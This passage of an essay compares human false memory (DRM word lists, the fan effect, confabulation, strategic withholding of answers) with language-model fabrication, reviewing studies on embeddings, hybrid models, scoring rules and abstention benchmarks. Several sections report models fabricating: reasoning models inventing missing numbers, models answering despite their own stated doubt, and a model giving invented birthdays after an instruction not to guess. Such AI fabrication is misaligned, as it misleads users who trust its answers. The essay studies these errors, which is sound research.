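In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), de Langis, Park and colleagues gave six open models 12 lists in one message, then asked about one word at a time in 168 more. They used 30 versions of the prompt, because small changes in wording can alter a model's answers. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 a similar test with eight lists. The models said yes to these shares of the words:

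| Model | Words on the lists | Critical lures | Other new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.8% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.1% | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.8% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.3% | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 11.4% | 5.3% |

Qwen2 7B accepted the most lures, but it accepted other new words just as often, so its errors were not specific to lures. Gemma 2 9B is the clearest case of a model accepting lures more often than other new words. The larger model in each family accepted almost none, whereas people accept about 70% of the lures on the lists de Langis and colleagues used. Cao and colleagues also tested two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and both rejected every lure.

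Cao and colleagues nevertheless count false memory among the ways in which models resemble people. GPT-4.1 accepted lures about twice as often as other new words, so the effect is in the same direction as in people. But Roediger and McDermott's students accepted lures as readily as words they had heard, while GPT-4.1's rate for lures was only about 6% of the way from its rate for other new words (5.3%) to its rate for words on the lists (100%). Calling this "human-like" hides the most striking feature of the human error, that people can hardly tell the lure from the real words.

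Hou and colleagues' 54 models accepted lures far more often, and it isn't clear why the studies disagree. Prompt wording may be part of the reason, since de Langis and colleagues found that changing it could reverse which of two models did better on a task.

When models resist the lures, it is probably because they still have access to the lists. GPT-4.1 recognised the words on a 12-word list perfectly, whatever their position, even after solving arithmetic problems before the test. A person who has just done arithmetic has already forgotten many of the exact words.

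### Familiar parts in new combinations

A harder test did confuse GPT-4.1. Cao and colleagues took it from research on the *fan effect*, in which people find it harder to recognise a fact about something when they have learned many other facts about it. The researchers made up names for objects and locations and told the model which objects were in which locations. Some objects had one location and others had as many as 20.

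After the model read 980 pairings, the researchers asked it whether it had read each of 1,960 pairings. Half of these were false, combining an object and a location that the model had only read about separately. The researchers repeated the test five times with new names.

When objects had one location each, GPT-4.1 accepted 97.0% of the true pairings and 16.9% of the false ones. When they had 20 each, it accepted 98.8% of the true pairings and 52.5% of the false ones. The model rarely rejected a true pairing, but with more locations it accepted far more false pairings made of familiar parts.

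The figure for 20 locations per object needs some caution. Pairing each of the 20 objects with all 20 locations should use up all 400 combinations, and the published description doesn't explain where the false pairings came from. But the rise began at three locations per object, when many combinations were still unused.

People show a similar pattern over a smaller range. In an experiment Lynne Reder and Brian Ross published in 1983, false alarms rose from 9% to 22% as the number of facts about each item went from one to four, and hits did not fall consistently. In a 1977 experiment, false alarms rose from 3% to 7% when the number of facts doubled, but hits also fell, from 98% to 90%.

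This is better evidence of a similarity than the DRM results, because the same change raised the same kind of error in people and in a model. It also gives a clue about the process behind the errors. According to ACT-R, an influential theory of human memory, each new fact about an object weakens the object's links to the other facts about it. True pairings should therefore become harder to recognise, but they did not for GPT-4.1.

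Its results fit better with *global matching* theories, in which a person compares a new item with everything in memory at once. A false pairing then seems more familiar the more often its parts have occurred. Cao and colleagues caution that theories with incompatible assumptions can predict the same errors.

The Turley story was also a false combination of familiar parts, including a real professor and a real university. But ChatGPT had no list of true combinations in its context to compare it with.

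### Does storing things by meaning make false memories inevitable?

*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) argues for the more ambitious claim that any memory organised by meaning, human or machine, will produce errors like these. Its argument uses *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to pieces of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. We can think of each list as a point in space, with *bed* close to *sleep* and far from *tax*.

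The researchers took the 24 published DRM lists and embedded every word with an existing program called BGE-large. They treated a word as remembered if its embedding was similar enough to those of the words on the list, and chose a similarity cut-off of 0.82, at which the system accepted no unrelated words. At that cut-off it accepted 14 of the 24 lures, or 58%. They compare this with a human rate of about 55% and emphasise that they adjusted nothing to get the match.

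The match is less impressive than it looks. The researchers call the cut-off a convention, and a stricter or looser one could have given a different rate. The 55% also corresponds to how often Roediger and McDermott's students wrote down the lure when recalling a list, but the embedding test is closer to recognition, since the system has to accept or reject a word it is given. In recognition tests, the students accepted the lure 81% of the time.

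The choice of program also matters. In a follow-up, *The Price of Meaning* (2026), Barman, Starenky and colleagues tried a different embedding program with its own cut-off, and it accepted only five of the 24 lures. The first program did rate lures as more similar to the lists than unrelated words were, and this held over a wide range of cut-offs.

The follow-up also contains a proof that some false recognition is unavoidable in systems of this type. Suppose three words on a list score 0.86, 0.90 and 0.94 for similarity, and the lure's point is the average of theirs. In the systems the proof covers, the lure's score is then the average of the three words' scores, 0.90. Any cut-off low enough to accept all three words will also accept the lure.

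Real lures are not exact averages, so the proof allows for some distance. If every word on the list scores at least *m* above the cut-off, and the lure lies within a distance *d* of some weighted average of the words, then:

lure's score ≥ cut-off + *m* − *d*

The system must therefore accept the lure whenever *d* is smaller than *m*.

The proof is sound, but it applies only if the system accepts every word on the list by a large enough margin. Barman and colleagues report that all 24 lures meet the condition. But the first program rejected ten of them at the cut-off that gave the 58% rate. For those ten lists, it must also have rejected some of the real words or accepted them only narrowly. So the proof can't account for the 58% rate, although it does explain why lures are hard to exclude without also rejecting real words.

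Language models can avoid this error. Barman and colleagues gave the same 24 lists to Qwen2.5-7B, and it rejected every lure. They argue that the lures are still mixed in with the list words in the model's internal activity, but that the model can also check the text itself. People have no transcript to check, so when they judge whether they heard *sleep*, they have to rely on the same memory that made it seem familiar.

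A keyword search also accepts no lures, because it ignores meaning and so does not match *sleep* with *bed*. But this makes it less useful, and it agreed with a search by meaning on only 15.5% of queries. The researchers, who declare financial interests in Dynamis Labs, conclude that a memory needs either an exact record or some way of checking its answers to avoid these errors without becoming much less useful.

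The embedding results show that related meanings are enough to produce errors of this kind in a very simple system. I would not take them as evidence that human false memories have a geometric cause, because we can't tell from a match between two percentages whether people make the same errors for the same reason.

### Taking the transcript away

If models resist lures because they can look back at the list, they should start to accept lures when they can't look back. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test this.

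Most chatbots rely on *attention*, which keeps a separate record for every word in the context, so that the model can look back at any of them. Some newer models are hybrids that also have a *recurrent state*, a summary of fixed size that the model updates as it reads. The researchers had hybrid models read a list, then erased one of these two stores before asking about a word. With both stores intact, all six models rejected every lure. With only the recurrent state, they said yes to these shares:

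| Model | Words on the list | Critical lures | Unrelated new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 98% | 87% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93% | 89% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48% | 29% | 1% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 72% | 45% | 0% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 99% | 99% | 18% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 100% | 72% | 0% |

Qwen3.5-9B accepted lures almost as often as words from the list but hardly ever accepted unrelated words, a pattern very similar to that of Roediger and McDermott's students. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts this pattern when only the gist of a list remains, although a summary could also preserve the words' associations with the lure.

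The models also mixed up parts of words. After seeing a list that included *sunflower* and *moonlight*, a model with only its recurrent state might say that the list had included *sunlight*. Qwen3.5-4B accepted 32% of such combinations, compared with 18% and 5% when the list contained only one of the two parts. Psychologists reported this type of error in people in 1992.

Some errors may come from the disruption itself, because a model never normally works with half of its memory missing. Qwen3.5-27B accepted 29% of the lures whichever store the researchers erased, although it also accepted 20% of unrelated words when it had only attention. In a less disruptive experiment, Afendulev and colleagues combined the attention records from one text with the recurrent state from another. This confirmed that facts came from attention and that the language of the answer came from the recurrent state,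 but the experiment did not involve lures.

Even so, this is the best evidence so far that a condition thought to cause the human error can also cause it in a language model. The same models that make no such errors when they have access to the words make many when they have only a summary.

### From the context to the weights

All of these experiments ask about text that the model has just read. When asked for rare events, a model has to answer from knowledge stored in its weights, and it can't look back at its training text. The weights represent an enormous amount of text in far less space, so much of the detail is gone. In that respect they are more like the recurrent state than like the list in the context, and we might expect more lure-like errors from them. This is only an analogy, though, because a model forms its weights and its recurrent state in different ways.

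Barman and colleagues conclude that similar facts interfere with one another in a model's weights, as they do in human memory. They asked Qwen2.5-7B 14,267 factual questions without documents, and grouped the questions by how many similar sentences they found in a collection from Wikipedia. The model answered all of the questions correctly when there were fewer than 50 similar sentences, 26% when there were 50 to 200, and 11% when there were more than 1,000.

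This may be right, but the evidence is weak. A perfect score is surprising for a small model and may come from very few questions. Questions with many similar sentences may also be harder for other reasons, such as being about minor films or footballers, of which there are thousands. And interference would predict that the model's wrong answers came from the neighbouring facts, which a low score doesn't show.

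Nobody appears to have run the obvious experiment, which is to train a model on DRM lists until they are in its weights and then test it for lures without showing it the lists. *Optimal forgetting* (2020) came fairly close by training a small generative program on Wikipedia excerpts and using it to simulate how people recall DRM lists. However, the program's weights held general knowledge about which words occur together, rather than the lists themselves. In the earlier simulation where Mistral 7B's version of "The War of the Ghosts" became distorted, the story did go into the weights, but a retold story has no single lure to count.

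The experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could invent several hundred people, give each one a list of related words, and train a model on sentences such as "Mara Venn's list includes *bed*, *rest* and *tired*." Then they would ask the model, with nothing else in its context, whether Mara Venn's list includes *sleep*. They would also ask whether *sleep* is on the list of a person whose words are all about the weather, to measure how often the model answers yes regardless of the list.

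Varying how many times the model sees each list would make the test more informative. People tend to forget the words on a list sooner than its theme. If the same is true of what a model stores in its weights, a model that has seen a list only a few times should recognise the real words poorly but still accept the lure. If the model instead loses both together, it would differ from people in the respect that matters for explaining their errors.

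Šardi and Repovš (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation*, propose giving people and language models parallel tasks that go beyond word lists and draw on long-term memory. They expect models to confabulate more when questions are vague. The paper is a study plan and contains no results.

### The case for a shared cause

The strongest reason to suspect a common cause is that human memory may itself depend on something like a generative model. Spens and Burgess (2024), in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, built a computer simulation of this idea. It has two parts:

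- One part stands for the hippocampus, a region of the brain that is important for forming new memories. It can store an event after a single exposure.
- The other stands for the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. It learns slowly, by trying to reconstruct events that the hippocampus replays during rest.

As training continues, the second part learns schemas, which are what events of a certain kind have in common. It can then rebuild an event from very little information. Suppose someone sees an unfamiliar animal in a forest. The trees and the path are much as expected, so the hippocampus needs to keep only the idea of a forest and a detailed record of the animal. This resembles Graesser and colleagues' explanation of why people remember the spilled soup.

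This kind of memory is efficient, but the schema fills in whatever the hippocampus hasn't stored in detail, so people will tend to remember the forest as more typical than it was. This bias should grow as the memory comes to depend less on the hippocampus and more on the neocortex.

In their 2026 paper, *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, Spens and Burgess used language models to simulate the neocortex. The simulated hippocampus stores a summary of each story and the passages that the language model predicts least well from that summary. The language model reconstructs the story from these, then trains on its reconstruction instead of the original. Each stage can therefore add a little more of what the model already tended to predict.

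If human memory works like this, people and models both learn by prediction, keep regularities better than details, and rebuild what they can't retrieve. We would then expect both to produce false details that are typical of their kind.

But the simulations can't show that human memory works this way. Spens and Burgess used a language model to represent the neocortex, so naturally their simulated memory behaves somewhat like a language model. They show that a system with this design can produce distortions like those in people, but a system with another design might do so too.

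### The case against

The same theory also suggests an important difference between people and language models, because a model that answers from its weights corresponds to only one of the theory's two parts, the slow learner. It has nothing like a hippocampus, which can store an event after one exposure and keep its surprising details separate. In the simulations, the slow learner is trained on each event many times before it can reproduce it, whereas a rare event may appear only once in a model's training text.

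People and models could get a rare event wrong for different reasons. A person who was there remembers part of it and fills in the rest. A model whose training data included only one sentence about the event may have retained nothing specific. Its account would then come entirely from general patterns, which is closer to guessing than to distorted memory.

In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026), de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues compare language models' errors with psychiatric symptoms and find them alike mainly in observable behaviour, such as filling gaps with something coherent. They consider the mechanisms fundamentally different, because models have no memory of experiences and no conscious self to which experiences could belong.

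A model's lack of a personal past matters less if we compare its fabrications with the right kind of human error. Psychologists distinguish *episodic memory*, which is memory of one's own experiences, from *semantic memory*, which is knowledge of facts. A false memory of being lost in a shopping mall is an episodic error. Wrongly believing that a bridge in another country collapsed in 1987 is a semantic error, and someone can make it without recalling ever having learned of the collapse. A model's fabricated bridge collapse resembles the semantic error much more closely, since neither requires a personal past. Unfortunately, nearly all the research on human false memory concerns episodic errors.

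Models' lack of information about sources may be a deeper problem. De Boer and colleagues note that models write fluently without keeping track of where their statements come from. People often forget where they heard something too, but they may still remember that it came from a film or a friend. If the human error depends on mistaking one source for another, a system that never stored the source can't make the same mistake. It could still form the same false belief, or at least produce the same false sentence.

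I think it's clearer that people and models face the same problem than that they share a process. Both have to answer from incomplete information, and both fill the gaps with what is usual. Results from the hybrid models suggest that the two can be more alike when a system keeps only a summary of what it has read. Nobody has shown that this also happens in a model's weights, where most fabrications about rare events would have to come from.

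### Hallucination or confabulation?

Some researchers would give language models' errors a name that implies part of the answer. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object to "hallucination" because in psychiatry it means perceiving something that isn't there, and a language model perceives nothing. They prefer "confabulation", the term for false details that people produce without meaning to deceive or recognising them as false. Doctors see it in patients with dementia or brain injuries, among others.

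De Boer and colleagues agree about chatbots but would keep "hallucination" for speech recognition programs such as OpenAI's Whisper, because these programs have a sound to misinterpret. Whisper sometimes transcribes words that nobody said, especially during silence or unclear speech. They also exclude cases in which a chatbot repeats a falsehood from its training data, since that is simply misinformation.

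"Confabulation" describes the behaviour better. Smith and colleagues recommend the term partly because they think it doesn't imply consciousness, but that claim is doubtful. They define confabulation as producing a false memory, and people who confabulate typically believe what they are saying. Calling a model's errors confabulations therefore suggests that the model has memories and beliefs, which is part of what is in dispute.

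Smith and colleagues also suggest that models probably confabulate because they choose words partly by chance. Omar and colleagues' results count against this, since removing the randomness did not significantly help. A model that always picks the most probable word will still fabricate if that word is wrong.

### Misremembering an event or making one up

Philosophers have drawn a more useful distinction. Sarah Robins separates errors according to whether the person has kept any information from the event in question. Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, sets out her scheme like this:

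| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Information kept from the event | Remembering | Misremembering |
| No information kept | Relearning | Confabulating |

The DRM error is Robins's main example of misremembering. Someone who wrongly remembers *sleep* must have kept something from the list, or they would have no reason to choose that word. Her example of confabulating is someone who falsely remembers getting lost in a mall. That person may draw on real shopping trips, but there was no such event for them to keep anything from.

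*Relearning* covers cases such as reading about a forgotten event in one's own diary and repeating what it says. Michaelian objects that an accurate report without any retained information could also be a lucky guess, which he calls *veridical confabulation*. If DeepSeek-V3 had guessed Kalai's birthday correctly by chance, its answer would have been true, but the process behind it would have been no better. Some of the true entries on a model's list of rare events may therefore not reflect knowledge.

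Michaelian would replace Robins's question about retained information with one about reliability. On his view, people misremember when a process that normally gives accurate results goes wrong, and confabulate when the process itself is unreliable. One brain-injured patient, asked about the day before, said he had won a race and that his prize was a piece of meat, which someone had put on his right knee. He had been a runner and had once hurt that knee in a race, so his answer contained information from his past, but he had combined it in a way unlikely to produce the truth.

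By this standard, the mall memories are not confabulations. Michaelian regards them as source-monitoring errors, because there is nothing wrong with imagining an event when asked to.

Michaelian's test is hard to apply to a language model because we can't tell from the model's behaviour what to count as a single process. A model might be right 99% of the time about famous bridge collapses and 15% of the time about obscure ones. If we count answering questions about bridges as one process, it could be reliable overall, and the errors about obscure bridges would be misremembering. The same errors would be confabulations if we count answering questions about obscure bridges as a separate process.

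Robins's question is easier to adapt. A model has no experience of the event, but we can ask whether it retained anything from text about the event. Suppose its training text describes a real bridge collapse in 1987, and the model gives the right bridge, town and cause but dates the collapse to 1978. It has probably misremembered. If the bridge never collapsed and no training text says it did, the model has confabulated, in Robins's sense. The test works best for models with public training data, because researchers can check what the text contained.

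A list of rare events can easily contain both wrong details about real events and events that never happened. The DRM experiments are much more relevant to the first kind of error than to the second, because they always start from a list that the model has read. A model that gives the wrong date for a real collapse may still hold information that points to the right one, and asking in another way might bring it out. If the collapse never happened, there is no correct date to find, and the model can avoid the error only by leaving the event off the list.

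## Does freedom to withhold an answer reduce false reports?

A witness who half remembers a red car can say "red" or "I don't know". The memory is the same either way, but the second answer can't mislead anyone. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, propose that people make this choice in three steps:

1. They retrieve the best answer they can find.
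2. They judge how likely it is to be right.
3. They report it only if that probability is above a threshold, which depends on what they stand to gain by being right and lose by being wrong.

Withholding answers affects two measures of memory differently. Suppose five people were at a meeting and a witness correctly names three. She has named 60% of the attendees, and 100% of her names are correct. If she also names someone who wasn't there, the first figure stays at 60% but the second falls to 75%. Koriat and Goldsmith call the first *quantity* and the second *accuracy*. Someone checking a list of supposed bridge collapses cares mostly about accuracy.

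They tested the model on 71 students at the University of Haifa, using 60 general-knowledge questions, such as who was the first emperor of Rome. The students first had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate the chance that each answer was right. They then took the test again, but could leave questions blank. Half of the students won one shekel for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer. For the others, a wrong answer cost ten shekels. The results for students who wrote their own answers, rather than choosing from a list, were:

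| | Quantity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Had to answer everything | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Free to withhold, small penalty | 38.0% | 76.4% |
| Free to withhold, large penalty | 38.5% | 88.1% |

The large penalty did not seem to lower quantity, but the students who faced it had done better on the first test. When Koriat and Goldsmith adjusted for this and included the multiple-choice test, the large penalty raised accuracy from 81.4% to 88.7% and lowered quantity from 44.6% to 39.1%.

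The students changed only about 1% of their answers between the two tests, so they became more accurate by leaving answers out rather than by remembering better. They relied heavily on their confidence to decide which answers to report. On average, they had rated the answers they later reported 89% likely to be right, and the ones they withheld 29%. A single confidence threshold for each student accounted for 92% of these decisions.

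Earlier experiments by the same researchers help explain why police interviewers are told to let witnesses talk freely before asking specific questions. People who recalled things freely were more accurate than people who had to choose from a list, but only because they could leave things out. When people choosing from a list could also skip questions, the difference nearly disappeared. An open question may therefore do little to improve accuracy if it requires a minimum number of answers, as Volokh's request for at least five examples did.

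### When confidence is no guide

Freedom to withhold helps only if people are less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones. In a second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith asked 30 students some misleading questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. Many people confidently say Sydney instead of Canberra. On these questions, accuracy rose only from 11.8% when the students had to answer every question to 21.0% when they could withhold answers. On ordinary questions that were about equally hard, it rose from 11.2% to 63.0%.

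The students used similar thresholds for both kinds of question, so the difference came from resolution, which is how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Anna, who was 60% sure of every answer in the earlier example, is an extreme case of poor resolution. No threshold can help her, because she will report either all her answers or none.

Because these experiments tested the students' knowledge of facts rather than memories of their own lives, they are closer to a model answering from its weights than most research on false memory is. They suggest that letting a model abstain should prevent many fabrications, but also lose some true answers and do little about errors the model is confident in.

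### When is an answer worth the risk?

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proposes scoring models in much the same way as the students. A right answer earns one point, abstaining earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is above zero when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only when *p* exceeds a chosen threshold *t*, the penalty should therefore be:

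*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or three points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At a 70% chance, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. Ordinary accuracy scoring has no penalty, so the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making.

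By the same formula, the ideal thresholds for the students in Haifa were 50% with the small penalty and 91% with the large one. Koriat and Goldsmith estimated that the students used thresholds of about 61% and 84%. The students therefore raised their threshold when the penalty was larger, but by less than was ideal. This may have been sensible, because the researchers had promised that nobody would have to pay if their losses exceeded their winnings.

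A model can't adjust to a penalty it isn't told about, so the paper recommends stating the scoring rule in the question. It tests this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. The prompts stated how much credit the models would get for abstaining, which creates the same incentives as a penalty. With one exception, the models abstained more as this credit rose.

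The models also scored better when they knew the rule. With a penalty of one point, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude's rose from 0.07 to 0.14 and Gemini's from 0.43 to 0.46.

With penalties of three and nine points, however, all four models scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering. A model scores below zero when the share of right answers among those it gives is below the threshold, so at a penalty of three, fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right.

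People, like models, respond to the stakes, but not enough when the stakes are high. With a ten-shekel penalty, the students needed about 91% accuracy to break even, but those who wrote their own answers averaged 88.1%.

### How many true answers does abstention cost?

The paper also compares how GPT-5-mini did on SimpleQA with no mention of scoring and when told to make its best guess. This is close to Koriat and Goldsmith's comparison of free and forced answers:

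| | Right when pushed to answer | Right when free to withhold | Accuracy when free to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, ordinary questions | 27.9% | 22.3% | 75.0% |
| Students, misleading questions | 11.8% | 7.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, SimpleQA | 21.8% | 16.0% | 43% |

The students' ordinary questions here are the full set from the second experiment, which was easier than the misleading set. When free to withhold answers, the students and GPT-5-mini lost almost the same number of right ones, about six per 100 questions, but the students' remaining answers were much more reliable. The students and the model answered different questions, so we can't conclude that people are better judges of what they know. The results show that a model can abstain often and still give more wrong answers than right ones.

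When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions per 100 but got only about six more right, so most of the answers it had withheld would have been wrong.

A model can also get help in deciding when to abstain. The researchers had each of the four larger models answer every question twice, then asked the same model whether the two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. With no scoring rule stated, the published scores imply these results:

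| | Right | Right, with check | Wrong | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model, but whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Per 100 questions, Gemini lost ten right answers and avoided 19 wrong ones, so the check is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. GPT-5 lost seven and avoided 30, which lowers that threshold to about a quarter. The check would look harmful for all four models on a test that counts only right answers.

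The human results predicted the main results for models. In both, withholding some answers makes the rest more accurate but loses some true answers, and how much is withheld depends on the stakes. Fabricated events are a harder case than SimpleQA, though, because SimpleQA asks about things that exist. The check for agreement, like semantic entropy, misses fabrications that the model repeats every time it answers.

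### Doubting and answering anyway

The students almost always acted on their doubts. *AbstentionBench* found that models don't always do so. It tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer. Some were about things nobody knows, some rested on a false premise, and others left out necessary information. For example, a user might ask how much of a drug to give a dog, at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight.

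The models did well on questions whose answers nobody knows, but struggled with the other kinds. Size made almost no difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion weights abstained about equally well.

The researchers compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from to see how training in step-by-step reasoning affects abstention. The reasoning models did better on questions that had answers, but on average they were 24% worse at abstaining when they should. They were worse at this even in mathematics, where they had received special training. When a problem lacked a necessary number, they often made one up.

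The models' written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a similar gap in reasoning models, which don't abstain even when they show internal signs that a question is unsolvable. In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, these models seem to have more trouble with the third step, deciding whether to report an answer, than with the second, judging it.

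The human results therefore did not predict what these models would do. We don't expect a person who writes "this can't be answered without the dog's weight" to name a dose in the next sentence.

But the result may not apply to reasoning models in general. It comes from two pairs of models, and giving OpenAI's o1 more time to reason had mixed effects. Among newer models, Fan and colleagues found opposite trends in GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek's models. What a developer rewards during training seems to matter more than whether the model reasons.

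*AbstentionBench* gives some direct evidence of how training affects abstention. It tested versions of Tülu 3 saved after each stage of training. In the first two stages, the model learned from example answers and then from preferences between answers. Both stages mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing information. Abstention got worse after the last stage, which rewarded the model for correct answers to mathematical problems and other tasks that a program could check. This would be expected if rewarding only right answers encourages guessing, although the change in what the model practised could also explain it.

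Training can instead score "I don't know" above a wrong answer. OpenAI's guidelines for its models already use this ranking, but don't specify how much worse a wrong answer is. Researchers should judge such training by how many right answers the model stops giving, as well as how many errors it avoids.

### Giving a less precise answer

People can also avoid errors by being vague. Someone who isn't sure that a bridge collapsed in 1987 might still be confident that it collapsed in the 1980s.

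In *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) asked 40 students questions with numerical answers, such as when the Berlin Wall fell. The students had to answer each question twice, once with a narrow range, such as two years, and once with a wider one, such as ten. They then imagined that they were expert witnesses before a government committee and chose which of the two answers to give.

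The narrow answers were right 32% of the time and the wide ones 75%. The students chose the narrow answer for 41% of the questions, even though the wide one was more likely to be right, and 59% of their chosen answers were right. They were more likely to choose the wide answer when the narrow one was wrong. The narrow answer was right 50% of the time when they chose it, but would have been right only 21% of the time when they chose the wide one.

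In a second experiment, the students also rated their confidence in each answer. Their confidence in the narrow answer best predicted their choice. This fits a simple extension of the threshold model, in which people give the most precise answer they are sure enough about.

But they were too sure of the narrow answers, giving them a 45% chance of being right on average when only 28% were right. They would probably have done better by giving vague answers more often.

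An answer can be too vague to be useful. For example, a forecast that inflation will be between 0% and 80% is almost certain to be right, but it tells people very little. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, therefore added a second threshold to the model, a minimum amount of information that an answer should contain. If no answer is both informative enough and likely enough to be right, the person has to sacrifice one or the other.

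Vagueness can also hide forgetting. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a study in which people recalled a filmed robbery soon afterwards or 40 days later. About 90% of their statements were right in both cases, but the later statements were less precise.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* suggests that a model could also give a vaguer answer, such as "sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30" for a birthday. However, most tests give no credit for vague answers.

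Nobody appears to have given models the same choice between a narrow and a wide answer, so the human result has not been tested on them. Researchers could use the same questions and add some about invented events. Answering "in the 1980s" may be a good way to express partial knowledge of a real collapse, but if the collapse never happened, the answer is still a fabrication and is harder to disprove than an exact date. Allowing vaguer answers should therefore reduce wrong details about real events, but not reports of events that a model has made up.

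### Warnings and instructions not to guess

Another way to discourage false reports is to warn people about them. Gallo, Roberts and Seamon (1997), in *Remembering words not presented in lists*, used DRM lists, in which the words all relate to a lure that is not presented, such as *sleep*. They told one group nothing about the illusion of remembering the lure, urged a second to avoid all false alarms, and explained the illusion to a third before the lists. The third group falsely recognised fewer lures than the other two, but still falsely recognised many.

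Telling people to be careful was therefore less effective than explaining the particular error to them. *Sleep* doesn't feel like a guess, so someone trying not to guess has no reason to reject it, but someone who knows about the illusion can look for the missing word while listening. *Effective Warnings in the Deese-Roediger-McDermott False-Memory Paradigm* supports this explanation, since warnings worked well when people could easily identify the missing word.

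Miller, Guerin and Wolford (2011), in *The Strategic Nature of False Recognition in the DRM Paradigm*, describe the illusion as reportedly unaffected by warnings. They are probably referring to warnings given after the list, which had no effect in the experiment by Roediger and colleagues.

On word lists, a warning had nearly the same modest effect on people and on the models that Hou and colleagues tested, so the human result predicted the result for models.

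Instructions in the prompt often work for facts that a model learned in training, even though they always come after the learning is over. If they were comparable to late warnings, they would not work at all. In *AbstentionBench*, a prompt that described the kinds of question a model shouldn't answer improved abstention in both reasoning models and others, without making them abstain much more often when they shouldn't. Omar and colleagues planted a false detail in each medical case and found that a prompt telling models to use only validated information and admit uncertainty reduced the share of answers that built on the detail from 66% to 44%.

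So the late-warning result did not predict what happened here, probably because a prompt can raise a model's threshold for answering even though it can't add to the model's knowledge. A higher threshold should prevent fabrications about which the model is already somewhat uncertain. It should do much less to prevent errors that are as confident as correct answers, like the false memory of *sleep* in people who have heard the list.

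This fits the finding by Kim and colleagues that allowing "I don't know" as an answer revealed doubt about many persistent errors, but not all. An instruction can also fail completely, as it did when DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays.

Every case in Omar and colleagues' experiment contained a false detail, so we don't know whether the prompt would also have made models doubt true ones. A better test for rare events would mix real and invented ones and compare three prompts, as Gallo and colleagues did with people. The first would contain no warning, the second an instruction not to guess, and the third a warning that models asked for rare events often combine a real place with an accident that never happened there. If models respond to these warnings as people did, the third prompt should prevent the most fabrications.

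### Can better recall avoid the trade-off?

People make fewer errors when they withhold answers or answer vaguely, but they also give less information. Helping them remember more might increase true reports without adding many false ones.

Koriat and Goldsmith note that paying people for each word they remember generally doesn't help them remember more, and that pressing them to produce more words adds mostly wrong ones. The *cognitive interview*, which Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed for questioning witnesses, instead gives people new ways to search their memory. The interviewer asks them to picture the scene, recall how they felt, report even details that seem unimportant, and go through the events in a different order. Experiments have generally found that this produces many more correct details and only slightly more errors.

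A model might get similar help from reasoning before it answers. Rewording a question often got a right answer from the models that Kim and colleagues tested, so the models evidently had information that the original wording didn't bring out. Reasoning could let a model approach a fact in several ways within one answer, much as a witness goes through events in a different order. However, if these approaches produce different answers and one is right, the model may still not be able to identify which.

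The evidence on whether reasoning reduces fabrications is mixed. Fan and colleagues found that reasoning reduced the number of wrong references in GPT-5's first answers to research questions but increased it in DeepSeek-V3.2's. These counts don't show how many correct references the models gave, so we can't tell whether reasoning improved recall or just changed how much the models wrote. The reasoning models in *AbstentionBench* gave more correct answers, but many of the gains were in mathematics, where a model can work out an answer instead of remembering it.

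The prediction from the cognitive interview therefore still needs a proper test on models, and there is reason to expect it to fail for rare events. Witnesses in those experiments had seen something, so searching their memory for longer could help them recall more of what they saw. Once a model has named the few bridge collapses it knows of, almost all the others it produces by searching longer will be false.

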